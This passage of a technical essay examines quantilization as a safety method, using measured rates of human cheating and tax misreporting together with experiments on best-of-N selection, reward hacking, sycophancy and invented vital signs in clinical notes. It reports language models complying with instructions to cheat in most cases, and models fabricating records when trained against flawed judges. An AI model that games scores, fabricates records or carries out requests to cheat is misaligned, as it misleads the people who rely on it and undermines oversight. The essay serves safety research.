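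In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language and, by their own account, asked for some cheating in about a quarter of them. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to 975 other people and to four language models, all now old. When asked to cheat completely, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time. Human agents often refused, even though they earned more by complying. Results were similar in a tax game in which cheating took money from the Red Cross, although the models complied less often. Across the two games, people carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for complete cheating, and the models roughly 60% to 95%.

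Those refusals lower β considerably. Suppose 10% of an employer's instructions ask for complete cheating. If employees carry out 25% to 40% of those instructions, they cheat on 2.5% to 4% of occasions, and a quantilizer based on their acts has at most a 25% to 40% chance of cheating at q = 0.1. If γ comes from models that comply 60% to 95% of the time, the limit is 60% to 95%. A designer who replaces human records with a model's output to save money could lose most of the protection without changing q.

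Adding a warning to the instructions reduced the models' compliance. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting die rolls and was placed at the end of the user's message. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had less effect. Köbis and colleagues point out that the most effective kind of warning is the hardest to use widely, because somebody has to write one for each task.

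Participants could also choose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. The records of agents people choose to employ are therefore likely to contain more cheating than those of agents in general.

### What auditors find in random tax returns

Tax audits measure conduct with real money at stake, and random selection avoids the bias that arises because auditors usually pick suspicious returns. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 people in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them. Evasion was close to zero for income that a third party, such as an employer, also reports, but substantial for income that only the taxpayer reports.

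US figures show the same contrast. According to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, Americans report wages with 99% accuracy but misreport about 55% of income with little or no third-party reporting, such as some farm income and rents. The IRS, the US tax authority, adds that people comply even better when third parties withhold tax as well as report income.

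The same taxpayer can be almost entirely honest about a salary and quite unreliable about cash income, so an agent that files returns needs a separate γ for each kind of income. If the designer pools them, the honest wage entries lower the average β and make the guarantee look stronger than it is for cash.

The US percentages are shares of money, whereas β is a share of acts. The British tax authority, HMRC, publishes both. Its *Tax gaps* (2024) estimates from random checks that 30% of Self Assessment returns, which taxpayers fill in themselves, declared too little tax in 2020–21, up from about 23% in the years before. The share was 39% for the self-employed and small partnerships and 24% for people without business income. The pandemic may explain part of the rise, but Tax Adviser's *The Tax Gap* reports even more errors the following year, in 43% of business returns and 53% of small companies'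 returns.

The share of tax that goes missing is smaller than the share of returns that are incorrect. For people without business income, HMRC's figures imply that about 8% of the tax due was missing before any enforcement, while 24% of returns were incorrect. For businesses, about 25% of the tax was missing and 39% of returns were incorrect. Many errors are small. Returns that were short by less than £500 made up 14% of all returns and nearly half of the incorrect ones.

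If U is the money the taxpayer keeps and γ is how people in the same position fill in the form, a quantilizer would tend to pass over the small errors. Since 30% of returns declare too little, and 16% are short by £500 or more, the top tenth of a population like this would consist entirely of returns that are short by at least £500. The average error would be larger than among the people who make errors now.

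### Mistakes, carelessness and evasion

Much of this missing tax isn't the result of fraud. Financial Planning Today reports that HMRC attributed 31% of the overall British tax gap (the difference between tax due and tax collected) in 2023–24 to failure to take reasonable care, 15% to error and 14% to evasion. If incorrect Self Assessment returns split in the same proportions, about 4% of all returns would involve deliberate evasion. At q = 0.1, the guarantee would then cap the probability of evasion at about 42%. Assuming the same proportions is crude, since deliberate evaders may underpay by more per return than people who make mistakes.

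The distinction matters for deciding whom to blame, but it matters less for selection, because the utility score doesn't include motive. Suppose 80% of taxpayers get the form right, 10% make an honest mistake in their own favor and 10% make an equally large one in the government's favor. The government loses nothing on average. But a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranks returns by money kept selects only the mistakes in the taxpayer's favor, even though every act in γ was innocent.

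Even the tax authority sometimes can't tell how to classify a return. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Small Firms Entering Formal Economy Vulnerable to Tax Errors* (2026) reports that an HMRC official, discussing carelessly filed business returns at a conference in April 2026, said the authority was struggling to pin down the behavior and called part of the range a "fuzzy gray area". As with the dinner with the old friend, whether returns in that area count toward β depends on who draws the line, and the official rates include an auditor's judgment on each one.

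Random audits also miss some violations, so the official figures are too low. Auditors can't find every undeclared cash payment, and Johnson calls for better measurement of what they overlook. A sample of returns also leaves out people who never file one.

The newest figures are often projections as well. The US estimates for 2022 are adjusted results from audits of 2014–2016 returns, and the IRS has delayed its 2025 update. In Britain, HMRC's estimate of the tax gap for 2022–23 rose from 4.8% in its 2024 edition to 5.7% in 2025 and 6.6% in 2026 (HMRC, 2026). Tax Policy Associates' *Cash is our preferred method of payment* (2026) explains that HMRC has no random-audit results yet for the two latest years, so it assumes the percentage is unchanged, and that audit data have generally pushed earlier projections up.

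An underestimate like this makes the guaranteed limit on a quantilizer's hidden cost too low. If that cost is unpaid tax, measured as a share of the tax due, the limit for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is ten times the human average. The limit would have been 48% of the tax due using the 2024 estimate, and it is 66% using the 2026 estimate for the same people in the same year.

### Where the guarantee still limits anything

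The table shows the measured rates next to the two values of q. Each limit is the highest violation probability the guarantee allows.

| Conduct | Measured rate (β) | Limit at q = 0.1 | Limit at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting US wages (share of money) | about 1% | 10% | none |
| Lying about one's own die rolls, in Köbis and colleagues' experiments | at most 5% | 50% | none |
| False reports of coin flips, out of all reports | 16% | none | none |
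| Too little tax declared, British returns without business income | 24% | none | none |
| Writing rules that make a machine cheat | 25% | none | none |
| Lying about a coin flip after losing | 31% | none | none |
| Too little tax declared, British business returns | 39% | none | none |
| Choosing training data that contains cheating | 50% | none | none |

At q = 0.1 the guarantee still limits the misreporting of wages, which an employer's records would expose, and the small lies that only one person in twenty told. At q = 0.01 it limits nothing in the table. It would cap the probability of a violation at 10% only if people committed that violation on no more than 1 in 1,000 occasions. None of these studies found a rate nearly that low, except perhaps for the misreporting of Danish income that third parties reported.

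The table covers everyday dishonesty, which researchers study because it is common enough to measure with a few hundred people. It doesn't include serious crimes, for which the guarantee may work well. A sample of a few hundred people will usually include nobody who has done something that one person in 1,000 does, so these studies provide little evidence about the acts that quantilizers handle best.

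Where the table gives no limit, violations can still be a minority of the chosen acts if honest acts score as high as dishonest ones. This happens with coin flips, because some people win honestly, but a taxpayer can't honestly keep more money than the law allows.

### Stop signs and blocked lanes

Driving is the most familiar case in which a machine learns from ordinary human conduct, including rule-breaking. Its β is hard to measure for a different reason than tax's is. The acts take place in public, but drivers slow down when they see a speed camera or a police car, so a count at a visible camera underestimates speeding on the rest of the road. A hidden sensor avoids this, but it doesn't show whether a driver was speeding to get home sooner or to get someone to hospital.

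Many drivers slow to a crawl at a stop sign instead of stopping. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars in the United States to disable a feature that let them roll through some junctions at up to 5.6 miles an hour if they detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The case shows that a regulator may refuse to accept a violation from a machine that it largely tolerates from people. It isn't an example of a machine that learned the behavior by imitating people, because Tesla deliberately designed it in.

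A car trained on recordings of ordinary drivers could learn to roll through stop signs without anyone intending it. Suppose only 5% of drivers stop completely. Exact imitation then breaks the rule 95% of the time, and no value of q guarantees anything better. To improve on this, the developer would have to reweight the recordings in favor of full stops. Raising full stops from 5% to 95% of the data makes each one 19 times as common, which requires a density cap of 19 before the quantilizer selects anything. Selecting the top tenth afterward raises the cap to 190.

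Reweighting the data toward full stops also makes anything else typical of full stops more common. If people mostly stop completely when a pedestrian is crossing or a police car is behind them, the reweighted data will contain far too many pedestrians and police cars. The developer would do better to compare full and rolling stops at similar junctions in similar traffic, but that requires many more recordings.

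Another approach is to start from better drivers. British law on self-driving vehicles uses "careful and competent" human drivers as its safety benchmark, which is a higher standard than the average driver. The law doesn't prescribe a training method, but a designer could build γ only from drivers who meet this benchmark. If 60% of drivers qualify, the density cap relative to all drivers at q = 0.1 rises modestly, from 10 to about 17. Leaving out reckless drivers should remove most of the dangerous overtaking, but plenty of careful and competent people probably roll through an empty junction.

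Some rule-bending is also worth keeping. Suppose a van has broken down beside a solid line that drivers may not cross. Of 100 drivers who come up behind it, 90 check that the road is clear and cross the line, 4 cross without looking, and 6 wait. β is 94% if we count every crossing, but 4% if we count only the dangerous ones. A filter that deletes every crossing leaves only the 6 drivers who waited, and a car that learned from them would hold up traffic until someone towed the van away.

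If U is speed and the drivers who don't look are the fastest, an unfiltered quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses among those 4 and 6 of the careful crossers, so it crosses without looking 40% of the time. A filter that removes just those 4 leaves only careful crossings to choose from. That filter is harder to build, because a camera can detect whether a wheel crossed the line, but a person has to judge whether the driver looked first.

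## Experiments that pick the highest-scoring acts from imperfect behavior

The careless drivers behind the van make up 4% of drivers but 40% of the quantilizer's choices, only because they are also the fastest. Audits and traffic counts can measure how common a violation is, but a designer also needs to know how violations score compared with everything else people do. Researchers have studied this directly in a few experiments, where they ranked imperfect behavior by a score, selected the highest-scoring acts, and checked what those acts were.

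### Quantilizers trained on people playing games

Carey ran the early direct test, using recordings of people playing three standard computer games. In each game, the agent's score differs from its true performance:

| Game | Human runs | Score the agent sees | True performance | What a maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish line quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
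| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time before falling plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points minus a penalty for one trick | Used the trick |

The pinball trick is the closest of these to rule-bending. A player can trap the ball between the upper-right bumpers and keep nudging the table so that the ball bounces there indefinitely and scores points. Carey supposes that the designer wants a high score without this trick, so the hidden reward includes a penalty of λ times the share of time the ball spends between the bumpers. The agent never sees this penalty.

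Carey's text doesn't give a value for λ or the rate at which the human players used the trick, which would be the β of the earlier sections. We therefore can't work out how much the 1/q guarantee limited the trick, or whether selecting high-scoring games made it more common.

Unlike someone who pads an expense claim, the players also had no rule against what they did, because Carey added the prohibition afterward. Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) describe in *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* how they collected such games. People played in a web browser, where one progress bar compared them with the best human player and another with a game-playing program, so they had a reason to use any trick they knew. Someone who knows about a rule may break it less often or less blatantly, so the pinball data can't show how a quantilizer treats violations that people try to hide.

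For each game, Carey trained neural networks to copy only the highest-scoring fraction q of human runs. An imitator copied all the runs, and a reinforcement learning agent maximized the score.

The quantilizers beat the maximizer on true performance in all three games. They did less well against the imitator, which is the more important comparison here, because imitation would leave violations at the human rate. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, but those with larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which is true only of the maximizers. (The methods section also gives a range for q of 0.125 to 0.5, so the one clear win over imitation falls outside it.)

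### Why the pinball agents did badly

Video Pinball is the only one of the three games in which the theory gives quantilizers a guarantee, because its hidden reward can never be positive. It seems more likely that the poor result came from the agents failing to reproduce the games they were supposed to copy than from the selection of high-scoring games also selecting the trick. If selection were the main cause, the agents' visible scores should have risen as q fell. Carey found no clear trend in the pinball scores, although scores did rise as q fell in the other two games.

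Kurin and colleagues found something similar with a different learning method and an earlier batch of 211 pinball games. They trained agents on games above various score thresholds, which is close to what a quantilizer does:

| Training data | Agent's average pinball score |
|---|---|
| All games | 8,823 |
| Top 50% | 11,216 |
| Top 25% | 24,351 |
| Top 5% | 17,775 |
| None (random button presses) | 30,368 |

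The best human game scored 67,150, but an agent trained on the top 5% of games did worse than random button presses. Selecting better games helped up to a point, but the agents copied all of them poorly. They also learned from the reward at each step, so they weren't pure imitators like Carey's. Still, the result makes imitation error a plausible cause of what Carey found.

Small samples probably also contributed. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer keeps about 38 of the Hopper runs, 9 of the Mountain Car runs and 4 of the pinball games. If a third of the top 1% of all human pinball games involved the trick, there would be about a 20% chance that none of four games drawn at random from that top 1% involved it, and about a 1% chance that all four did. The agent's behavior would depend heavily on which four games happened to be recorded.

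Carey's networks predicted how a person would move each joint, and the Hopper agents then made the average predicted movement, which also departs from the theory. If half the people in some position push a joint forward and half push it backward, the average is no push at all, which may be something nobody did. A true quantilizer would pick one of the two pushes at random. Averaging can therefore break the density cap, so the success in Hopper is only weak evidence about the 1/q guarantee, though it is evidence for copying good runs.

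Copying the top Hopper runs worked because forward lean correlates with true performance in the human runs, so the runs with the most lean tended to be good. The maximizer leaned much further than people do, to a range where the correlation no longer held. Quantilizers were designed for this kind of failure, not for scores like money recovered, which are already misleading within ordinary conduct.

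### Selecting among a language model's filtered answers

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply quantilization itself to language models or AI agents. The nearest experiments use best-of-N, which makes an act at most N times as likely as it is in the base distribution, the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. Wachi and colleagues separated contamination from amplification in their theorems and also measured both.

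They began with a simulation in which 39% of candidate answers are safe and pass a filter, 1% are unsafe and pass it, and the filter correctly rejects the remaining 60%. The contamination, meaning the unsafe share of the answers that pass, is therefore 2.5%. A safe answer has a true reward of 0.8 and an unsafe one 0.2. The score adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones, so most unsafe answers score badly but a few score extremely well.

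The system returned an unsafe answer 2.3% of the time with one draw and 99.96% of the time with 8,192 draws, while the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Picking at random among the answers that passed kept the unsafe rate near 2.5%. Wachi and colleagues' capped reweighting rule kept the rate between 1.5% and 2.4% at its standard setting.

The unsafe share in this simulation depends heavily on the amount of error. With an error of 0.6 instead of 1.0, it reached about 70% at 8,192 draws. When Wachi and colleagues gave unsafe answers the same small error as safe ones, it fell to zero by 32 draws, so drawing more candidates isn't harmful in itself.

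The same figures imply that if a quantilizer with q = 0.1 selected among the answers that pass the filter, about 5% of its choices would be unsafe. That is twice the contamination but well below the 25% that the κ/q bound allows. The unsafe share would be about a third at q = 0.01 and nearly all at q = 0.001. A moderate q works well here because most unsafe answers score low. False expense claims all score high, so they would fill the top tenth at a much lower level of contamination.

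The language-model experiment used 714 test requests from three collections of harmful prompts. For each one, Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from 2024. The system accepted answers that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, rated at least 0.95 for safety. A reward model called Beaver ranked the accepted answers. A third model, the HarmBench classifier, labeled which of the chosen answers were unsafe.

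Best-of-N can return an unsafe answer in two ways. Sometimes only unsafe answers have passed the filter, so the system has nothing else to return. Wachi and colleagues call this unsafe-only exposure. At other times, safe answers have passed too, but an unsafe one scores higher than all of them. They counted these outcomes separately, leaving out cases where no answer passed the filter:

| Filter and score | Unsafe, N = 1 | Unsafe, N = 256 | Only unsafe answers passed, N = 256 | Unsafe answer outranked every safe one, N = 256 |
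|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With one draw there is no competition, so every failure is a case of exposure. More draws make it likely that at least one safe answer passes, and exposure nearly disappears. By N = 256, almost all failures happen because an unsafe answer outranks the safe ones. This split suggests that the failure rate goes up because of competition, rather than because more draws let more unsafe answers through the filter.

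The second row is the most informative for human rule-breaking. Wachi and colleagues replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the same answers, filter decisions and safety labels. Selection with Skywork lowered the unsafe share from 9.1% to 6.8%, whereas selection with Beaver had raised it to 13.4%. The density cap and the contamination were identical, so only the ranking can explain the difference. The expense example illustrates the same effect with invented figures.

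The ranking of the selection rules also reversed with Skywork, which can happen when safe answers score highest. At N = 256, the capped reweighting rule returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, and plain best-of-N did so 6.8% of the time.

Even with Beaver, the unsafe share grew only by a factor of about 1.5, far less than a density cap of 256 allows, partly because many requests had no unsafe answers to amplify. In the run with ShieldGemma, a safety filter from Google, the highest-scoring answer was unsafe in 35% of the cases where both safe and unsafe answers had passed the filter. These unsafe selections made up 13.8% of all cases, so both kinds of answer had passed in only about 39% of cases. In the other 61%, more ranking pressure could not change whether the chosen answer was safe.

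These percentages can't be used as rates of human misconduct, because the base distribution was a model answering harmful requests and another model labeled the answers for safety. Wachi and colleagues don't treat those labels as ground truth. One classifier might label a borderline answer safe and another might label it unsafe, and the experiment records only one label for each answer.

A researcher could use the same answers to test a quantilizer directly. For each request, they could pick at random from the highest-scoring tenth of the answers that passed, such as the top 26 of 256, and compare the share of unsafe picks with the shares from imitation and best-of-10. The test would be easy to run and would show how far the result for a typical q is from the worst case.

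*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) offers a little related evidence from robotics. It tests models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In the condition with output noise, always taking the best of 75 candidates led to violations 9.8% of the time. A softened rule that picks at random but favors higher scores, similar in spirit to a quantilizer, led to violations 8.2% of the time. It also completed slightly more tasks safely, 45.8% against 44.5%. These gains are modest, and most of the violations remained.

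### Why random audits miss the acts that selection finds

The filter in the expense example left five false claims among 770. An auditor who checks 100 of those claims at random has about a 50% chance of finding none of the false ones, but all five are among the 77 highest-scoring claims, so checking only those would find them all. Random checks give a fair picture of ordinary conduct, but a quantilizer selects from the highest-scoring part of it.

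Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study this problem for language models. In their setting, a designer who can afford only a few expert labels uses them to correct a cheap automatic judge, then trains a model against that judge. Designers usually have experts label random outputs from the untrained model. Those labels will probably miss any kind of output that the judge overrates but the model rarely produces, and training then makes that kind of output common.

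They analyze a simple case with one good output and K bad ones, which share a small total probability ε. The judge wrongly scores every bad output above the good one, and a label corrects the judge only for the output that received it. A random draw hits any particular bad output with probability ε/K, so finding them all takes on the order of (K/ε)·log K labels. The best sampling method needs on the order of K·log K. If the bad outputs have a total probability of 3%, random auditing therefore takes roughly 33 times as many labels. The judge's average squared error shrinks in proportion to ε, so the judge looks accurate on ordinary samples even though training against it is dangerous.

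Their remedy is "envelope sampling". For each output, they find the highest probability it could get from training against any scoring function within a set distance of the judge. They then draw outputs for labeling in proportion to these maximum probabilities. In practice, this can mean training a model against the uncorrected judge, drawing outputs from it, and accepting the rarer ones more readily.

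Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A language model answered trivia questions after the user had said they believed a wrong answer. It had to choose between the correct answer and the user's, and before training it chose the user's 3.1% of the time. The researchers instructed the judge to reward agreement with the user. By their exact calculation, training against that judge raised the error rate to 37.7%.

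After 256 labels, the error rate was 2.1% with answers from the envelope but still above 33% with ordinary answers, because about 97% of the labels on ordinary answers were on correct ones. Collecting all 116 possible labels, two for each of 58 questions, took about 450 envelope draws but more than 14,000 ordinary ones.

That comparison probably exaggerates the difficulty of a real audit. Each label corrected the judge for one answer to one question, whereas an auditor who saw three sycophantic answers would probably recognize the pattern and change the judge's instructions. But the count of 450 labels leaves out the work of finding answers to label. In the sycophancy tests, getting one envelope sample by drawing and rejecting answers would have taken from about 10 to 13 billion attempts, depending on the setting. Dandapanthula and colleagues could calculate the probabilities directly because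 each question had only two possible answers.

### Invented vital signs

The second experiment allowed the corrections to generalize. A language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of conversations between doctors and patients, and a second model graded the notes for completeness. The grading rules gave credit for recording vital signs even if nobody had measured them. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note recorded a blood pressure of 120/80, a pulse of 72 and three other invented readings, and the second model gave it full marks.

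This is more like a stretched expense claim than an outright invention. The numbers are consistent with what the doctor said, and a hurried person might write them down without thinking of it as lying. But they are still false records, and the judge rewards them.

Dandapanthula and colleagues got labels for eight notes, chosen either at random or by envelope sampling, and had another model rewrite the grading rules based on the labels. They then trained the note-writing model against the revised judge. A stronger language model, rather than physicians, supplied the labels and rated the final notes for quality.

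| | Before training | Random audit, after 128 updates | Envelope audit, after 128 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality rating, from 0 to 1 | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

After 32 updates, both groups had a fabrication rate of 0.5%. The difference appeared only with more training, so an early check would have made the random audit look good enough.

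One set of rules rewritten after random audits did state that "vitals normal" doesn't justify inventing individual readings. But the rules from random audits only capped or reduced the score for the affected part of a note, while those from envelope audits gave that part the minimum score. The partial penalty may have left some reward for inventing numbers. In general, identifying a borderline act as a problem isn't enough if the act still improves the score.

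The size of the difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 41 percentage points. Dandapanthula and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times, and one repetition produced 26 of the roughly 38 notes with severe fabrication in the random-audit group. In a separate check, they kept the notes and rules from one repetition and trained two more models for 64 updates. Severe fabrication appeared in 10 of 128 notes for the envelope and 15 of 128 for the random audit, a much smaller gap.

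A designer may not need the full envelope method. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that labeling outputs from a model trained on the uncorrected judge was enough in both experiments. The envelope method works better when the judge overrates several rare outputs by different amounts, because the trained model then mostly produces the most overrated ones and the others rarely appear.

A simple approach is to audit the acts the quantilizer selects. If false claims are up to ten times as common there as in the base distribution, an auditor needs as little as a tenth as many checks to find one. Random audits still work for the original expense claims, where 100 checks would find about five false ones. They are less reliable after filtering, because the remaining violations are rare enough for an auditor to miss but may still score high enough for the quantilizer to choose.

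### People who respond to the score

All these experiments select from a fixed set of runs or a fixed model, but people can change their behavior when they learn how somebody will use it. A discussion under *When to use quantilization*, a companion post to Carey's paper, considers teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Teaching to the test raises scores but harms students' education. One commenter argued that a pass mark could help, because good teachers who were confident of passing would have no reason to teach to the test, although bad teachers still would.

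A reply considered a school that picks a teacher at random from those above some performance threshold. This works if the base distribution contains only a limited amount of "counterfeit performance", which isn't guaranteed. All the teachers might exploit the tests as far as they can, and then no choice of q would find one who doesn't.

Researchers could test this with the die-rolling games. In a version that secretly records each true roll, they could rank the reports by payout, keep the top tenth and count the lies. They could then tell a second group that an agent will copy the highest-paying tenth of the group's reports, and compare how often the two groups lie.

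## Experiments that filter or reweight imperfect demonstrations

A designer can clean the recordings of people's behavior before an agent learns from them, whether or not those people respond to the score. The formulas for filters and weights assume that the agent then picks from exactly the acts that remain. But a real agent learns a general pattern from those acts and applies it in situations nobody recorded, so it may still behave badly after training on cleaned data.

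Many of the direct tests come from robotics and simulated control, where a program can count every violation. They usually compare a cleaning method with behavioral cloning, which trains a network to predict what the demonstrator would do in each situation. Cloning is imitation with q = 1, so its violations come from the data or from learning errors, not from selection.

### Subtracting known bad examples

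Bad examples are sometimes easier to collect than good ones. Cars that crash leave black-box recordings, and chatbot users report toxic answers. Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE*, use a small set of demonstrations labeled as bad to clean a large unlabeled set that mixes good and bad. If a share α of the mixture is bad, then

mixture = (1 − α) · good + α · bad,

and rearranging gives

good = (mixture − α · bad) / (1 − α).

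This reweighting raises no act's probability by more than a factor of 1/(1 − α), the same cap as for a filter that removes a share α of the data. Because α is unknown, the method uses the largest value that leaves no act with a negative probability. That choice works well if bad demonstrators often do something that good ones almost never do.

The subtraction can fail in the expense claims example. Suppose half of the false claims, which are 5% of the total, are for invented dinners and half are for invented hotel nights, but all the labeled examples are dinners. The largest possible α is then 2.5%. Subtracting with that α removes every invented dinner but no invented hotel nights, which make up 2.6% of the remaining claims. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could still file a claim for an invented hotel night up to 26% of the time.

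The method can also leave most borderline acts in the data. Suppose the labeled examples are half false claims and half stretched ones. The method subtracts both in equal amounts until one kind runs out. The false claims run out first, so stretched claims fall only from 25% of the data to 22%, still more than enough to fill the top tenth.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks, using a mix of runs from agents trained to respect a safety constraint and agents trained to ignore it. On three tasks (balancing a pole, walking on two legs and walking on four), the agent trained on the reweighted data violated the constraint less than agents trained by plain cloning or three other methods, and it earned about as much reward. Its worst runs on the pole task were no better than theirs, because some starting positions make a violation unavoidable. Violations also fell in two navigation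 tasks, but in one of them the reward was low too.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, got much less from SafeDICE. In most of their six tasks, it did about as well as cloning the uncleaned data. They attribute this to its assumption that every run is either low-cost or high-cost, whereas their data included everything in between. If they are right, SafeDICE is poorly suited to human rule-bending, which also comes in degrees.

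Their data also show how violations relate to reward. From a public collection, they used every run that earned more than half the available reward, regardless of safety cost. They then labeled 50 runs per task as bad, choosing them at random from the 30% of these runs with the highest safety cost.

| Task | Average cost, all runs | Average cost, bad runs | Extra reward earned by bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|
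| Two-legged walker with a speed limit | 125 | 616 | 43% |
| Swimmer with a speed limit | 110 | 155 | 28% |
| Four-legged "ant" with a speed limit | 122 | 460 | 12% |
| Circling inside a boundary | 130 | 248 | 9% |
| Reaching goals | 39 | 84 | 13% |
| Pressing buttons | 85 | 169 | 13% |

The bad runs earned more reward in all six tasks, even though nobody picked them for their reward. A quantilizer that ranked these runs by reward would therefore probably amplify violations, most of all for the walker. (Averages don't show how many of the bad runs would reach the top tenth, and trained programs produced the runs, not people.)

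OSIL, the method Burnwal and colleagues propose, trains a cost model instead of sorting runs into two groups. The model learns to give a labeled bad run a higher total cost than a run drawn at random from the whole collection. Some of the random runs are worse than the labeled one, but the comparison is right on average. The agent then imitates the whole collection, with a penalty for actions that the model predicts will lead to high costs later.

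Cloning the uncleaned data reproduced its high reward and high cost. OSIL kept the reward competitive and brought the cost close to that of a reference agent that had seen the true rewards and costs. But the cost model only partly recovered the true costs in three of the six tasks. In the goal and button tasks, the agent also earned less reward than it did with the true costs, so it was probably avoiding some useful, harmless behavior.

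In the circling task, results got gradually worse as Burnwal and colleagues cut the number of labeled bad runs from 50 to 5, because fewer examples cover fewer ways of misbehaving. Replacing up to half of the labeled runs with ordinary ones also worsened results. Jang and colleagues expected a similar decline with fewer labels, though their method's lead over the others grew.

### Selecting for performance after filtering

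Besides cleaning the data, a quantilizer selects for a high score. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison close to this in *DexDICE*. For each of 38 simulated tasks, they took ten safe runs, ten high-performing runs that might be unsafe, and a large unlabeled collection. They trained one classifier to recognize behavior like the safe runs and another to recognize behavior like the high-performing runs.

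The safety filter rejects about 1% of the actions in the known safe runs. A task counts as safe if the agent's average cost stays within a limit, so a "safe" agent may still commit some violations. The table gives averages over all 38 tasks, with cost scaled so that the limit is 1.

| Training method | Safe tasks, out of 38 | Average cost | Average return (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone the high-performing runs | 5 | 1.81 | 0.55 |
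| Clone only actions that pass the safety filter | 19 | 1.12 | 0.22 |
| Clone only actions that pass both filters | 3 | 2.04 | 0.65 |
| Match the high-performing and the safe runs together | 32 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| DexDICE | 31 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

The safety filter alone raised the number of safe tasks from 5 to 19 but cut the return by more than half. Adding the performance filter restored the return but eliminated the safety gain. The average cost rose above that of cloning the high-performing runs with no filter.

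This is the most worrying result here for a quantilizer that filters first and selects afterward. One explanation is that the unsafe actions the filter missed were concentrated among the high performers, as in Wachi and colleagues' theory, but Seo and colleagues didn't test for that. The performance filter also measures resemblance to ten particular runs, some of which may have been unsafe, rather than utility. A score that rewarded safe and unsafe behavior equally might do less damage.

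The last two rows differ in how they use the safe runs. Matching the safe runs means copying how often the safe demonstrator takes each action, so the method also copies the demonstrator's slowness. DexDICE uses the safe runs only to decide which actions are allowed, and otherwise stays as close as it can to the high-performing runs. Compared with matching, DexDICE was safe in almost as many tasks, and its return was about 40% higher.

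Seo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an ideal agent restricted to approved actions has a high probability of never entering the unsafe region. The trained agent falls short of this ideal because its network draws each action from a bell curve, which gives every possible action some probability, including those the filter removed from the data. Moving each proposed action to an approved one before the robot carries it out reduces the problem substantially and has only a modest downside, but can't eliminate the problem because the agent may reach a situation with no approved action. Even so, a designer who has a filter should probably apply it to the agent's choices as well as to its training data.

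### Deleting what is unusual

SafeDICE and OSIL need somebody to label bad examples. Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, avoid this by treating disagreement with the majority as a sign of error. They also try to save the good parts of flawed recordings. Someone teaching a robot arm to put broccoli in a drawer may fumble the pick-up and then close the drawer perfectly. Their method works as follows:

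1. A network learns to predict the demonstrators' actions, and gives little weight to recordings whose actions, path or end point don't fit the rest.
2. A script divides each recording into steps, such as picking up the object, placing it, and closing the drawer.
3. The method measures how far each step lies from the typical way of doing it in the good recordings, and deletes a set number of the most unusual steps.

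On a real robot arm, with 40 good recordings and 20 flawed ones, the choice of training data made a large difference:

| Training data | Success on the full task |
|---|---|
| All 60 recordings | 15% |
| Only the 40 good recordings | 15% |
| Recordings that fit the majority, kept or discarded whole | 45% |
| GiB, which keeps the good steps | 70% |

The loss of useful behavior from discarding whole recordings can't explain the entire gap, because the third row also discards whole recordings and did three times as well as the 40 recordings known to be good. Something else must explain part of it, perhaps luck in training. Each of the first two rows also rests on only 20 trials, with three successes. In simulation, with real mistakes by five people who had no technical background, the differences were much smaller. Average success over four tasks was 65% with all the data, 71% after removing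 the recordings known to be flawed, and 73% with GiB.

Deleting too much also lowers performance. In a task that involves fitting a nut over a peg, success was highest when the method deleted 40 steps and fell when it deleted more.

All these figures measure whether the robot finished the job, not whether it broke a rule. GiB also relies on good demonstrations outnumbering bad ones. That assumption usually holds for clumsy mistakes but often fails for routine rule-bending. If only 5% of drivers stop completely at a stop sign, a filter of this kind would delete the complete stops because they are unusual.

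It might also delete the rare good plans that a quantilizer is meant to find. In one coffee-making recording, the method's measure of deviation spiked when the robot nudged a coffee pod upright, a useful correction that rarely appeared elsewhere in the data.

Keeping the good parts of a flawed record still seems sensible for expense claims. If an employee files nine correct claims and one false one for the same trip, there is little reason to delete all ten. But the parts aren't always independent. If the false claim is for a hotel night that never happened, a claim for breakfast the next morning might well pass the filter.

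### Penalties compared with hard filters

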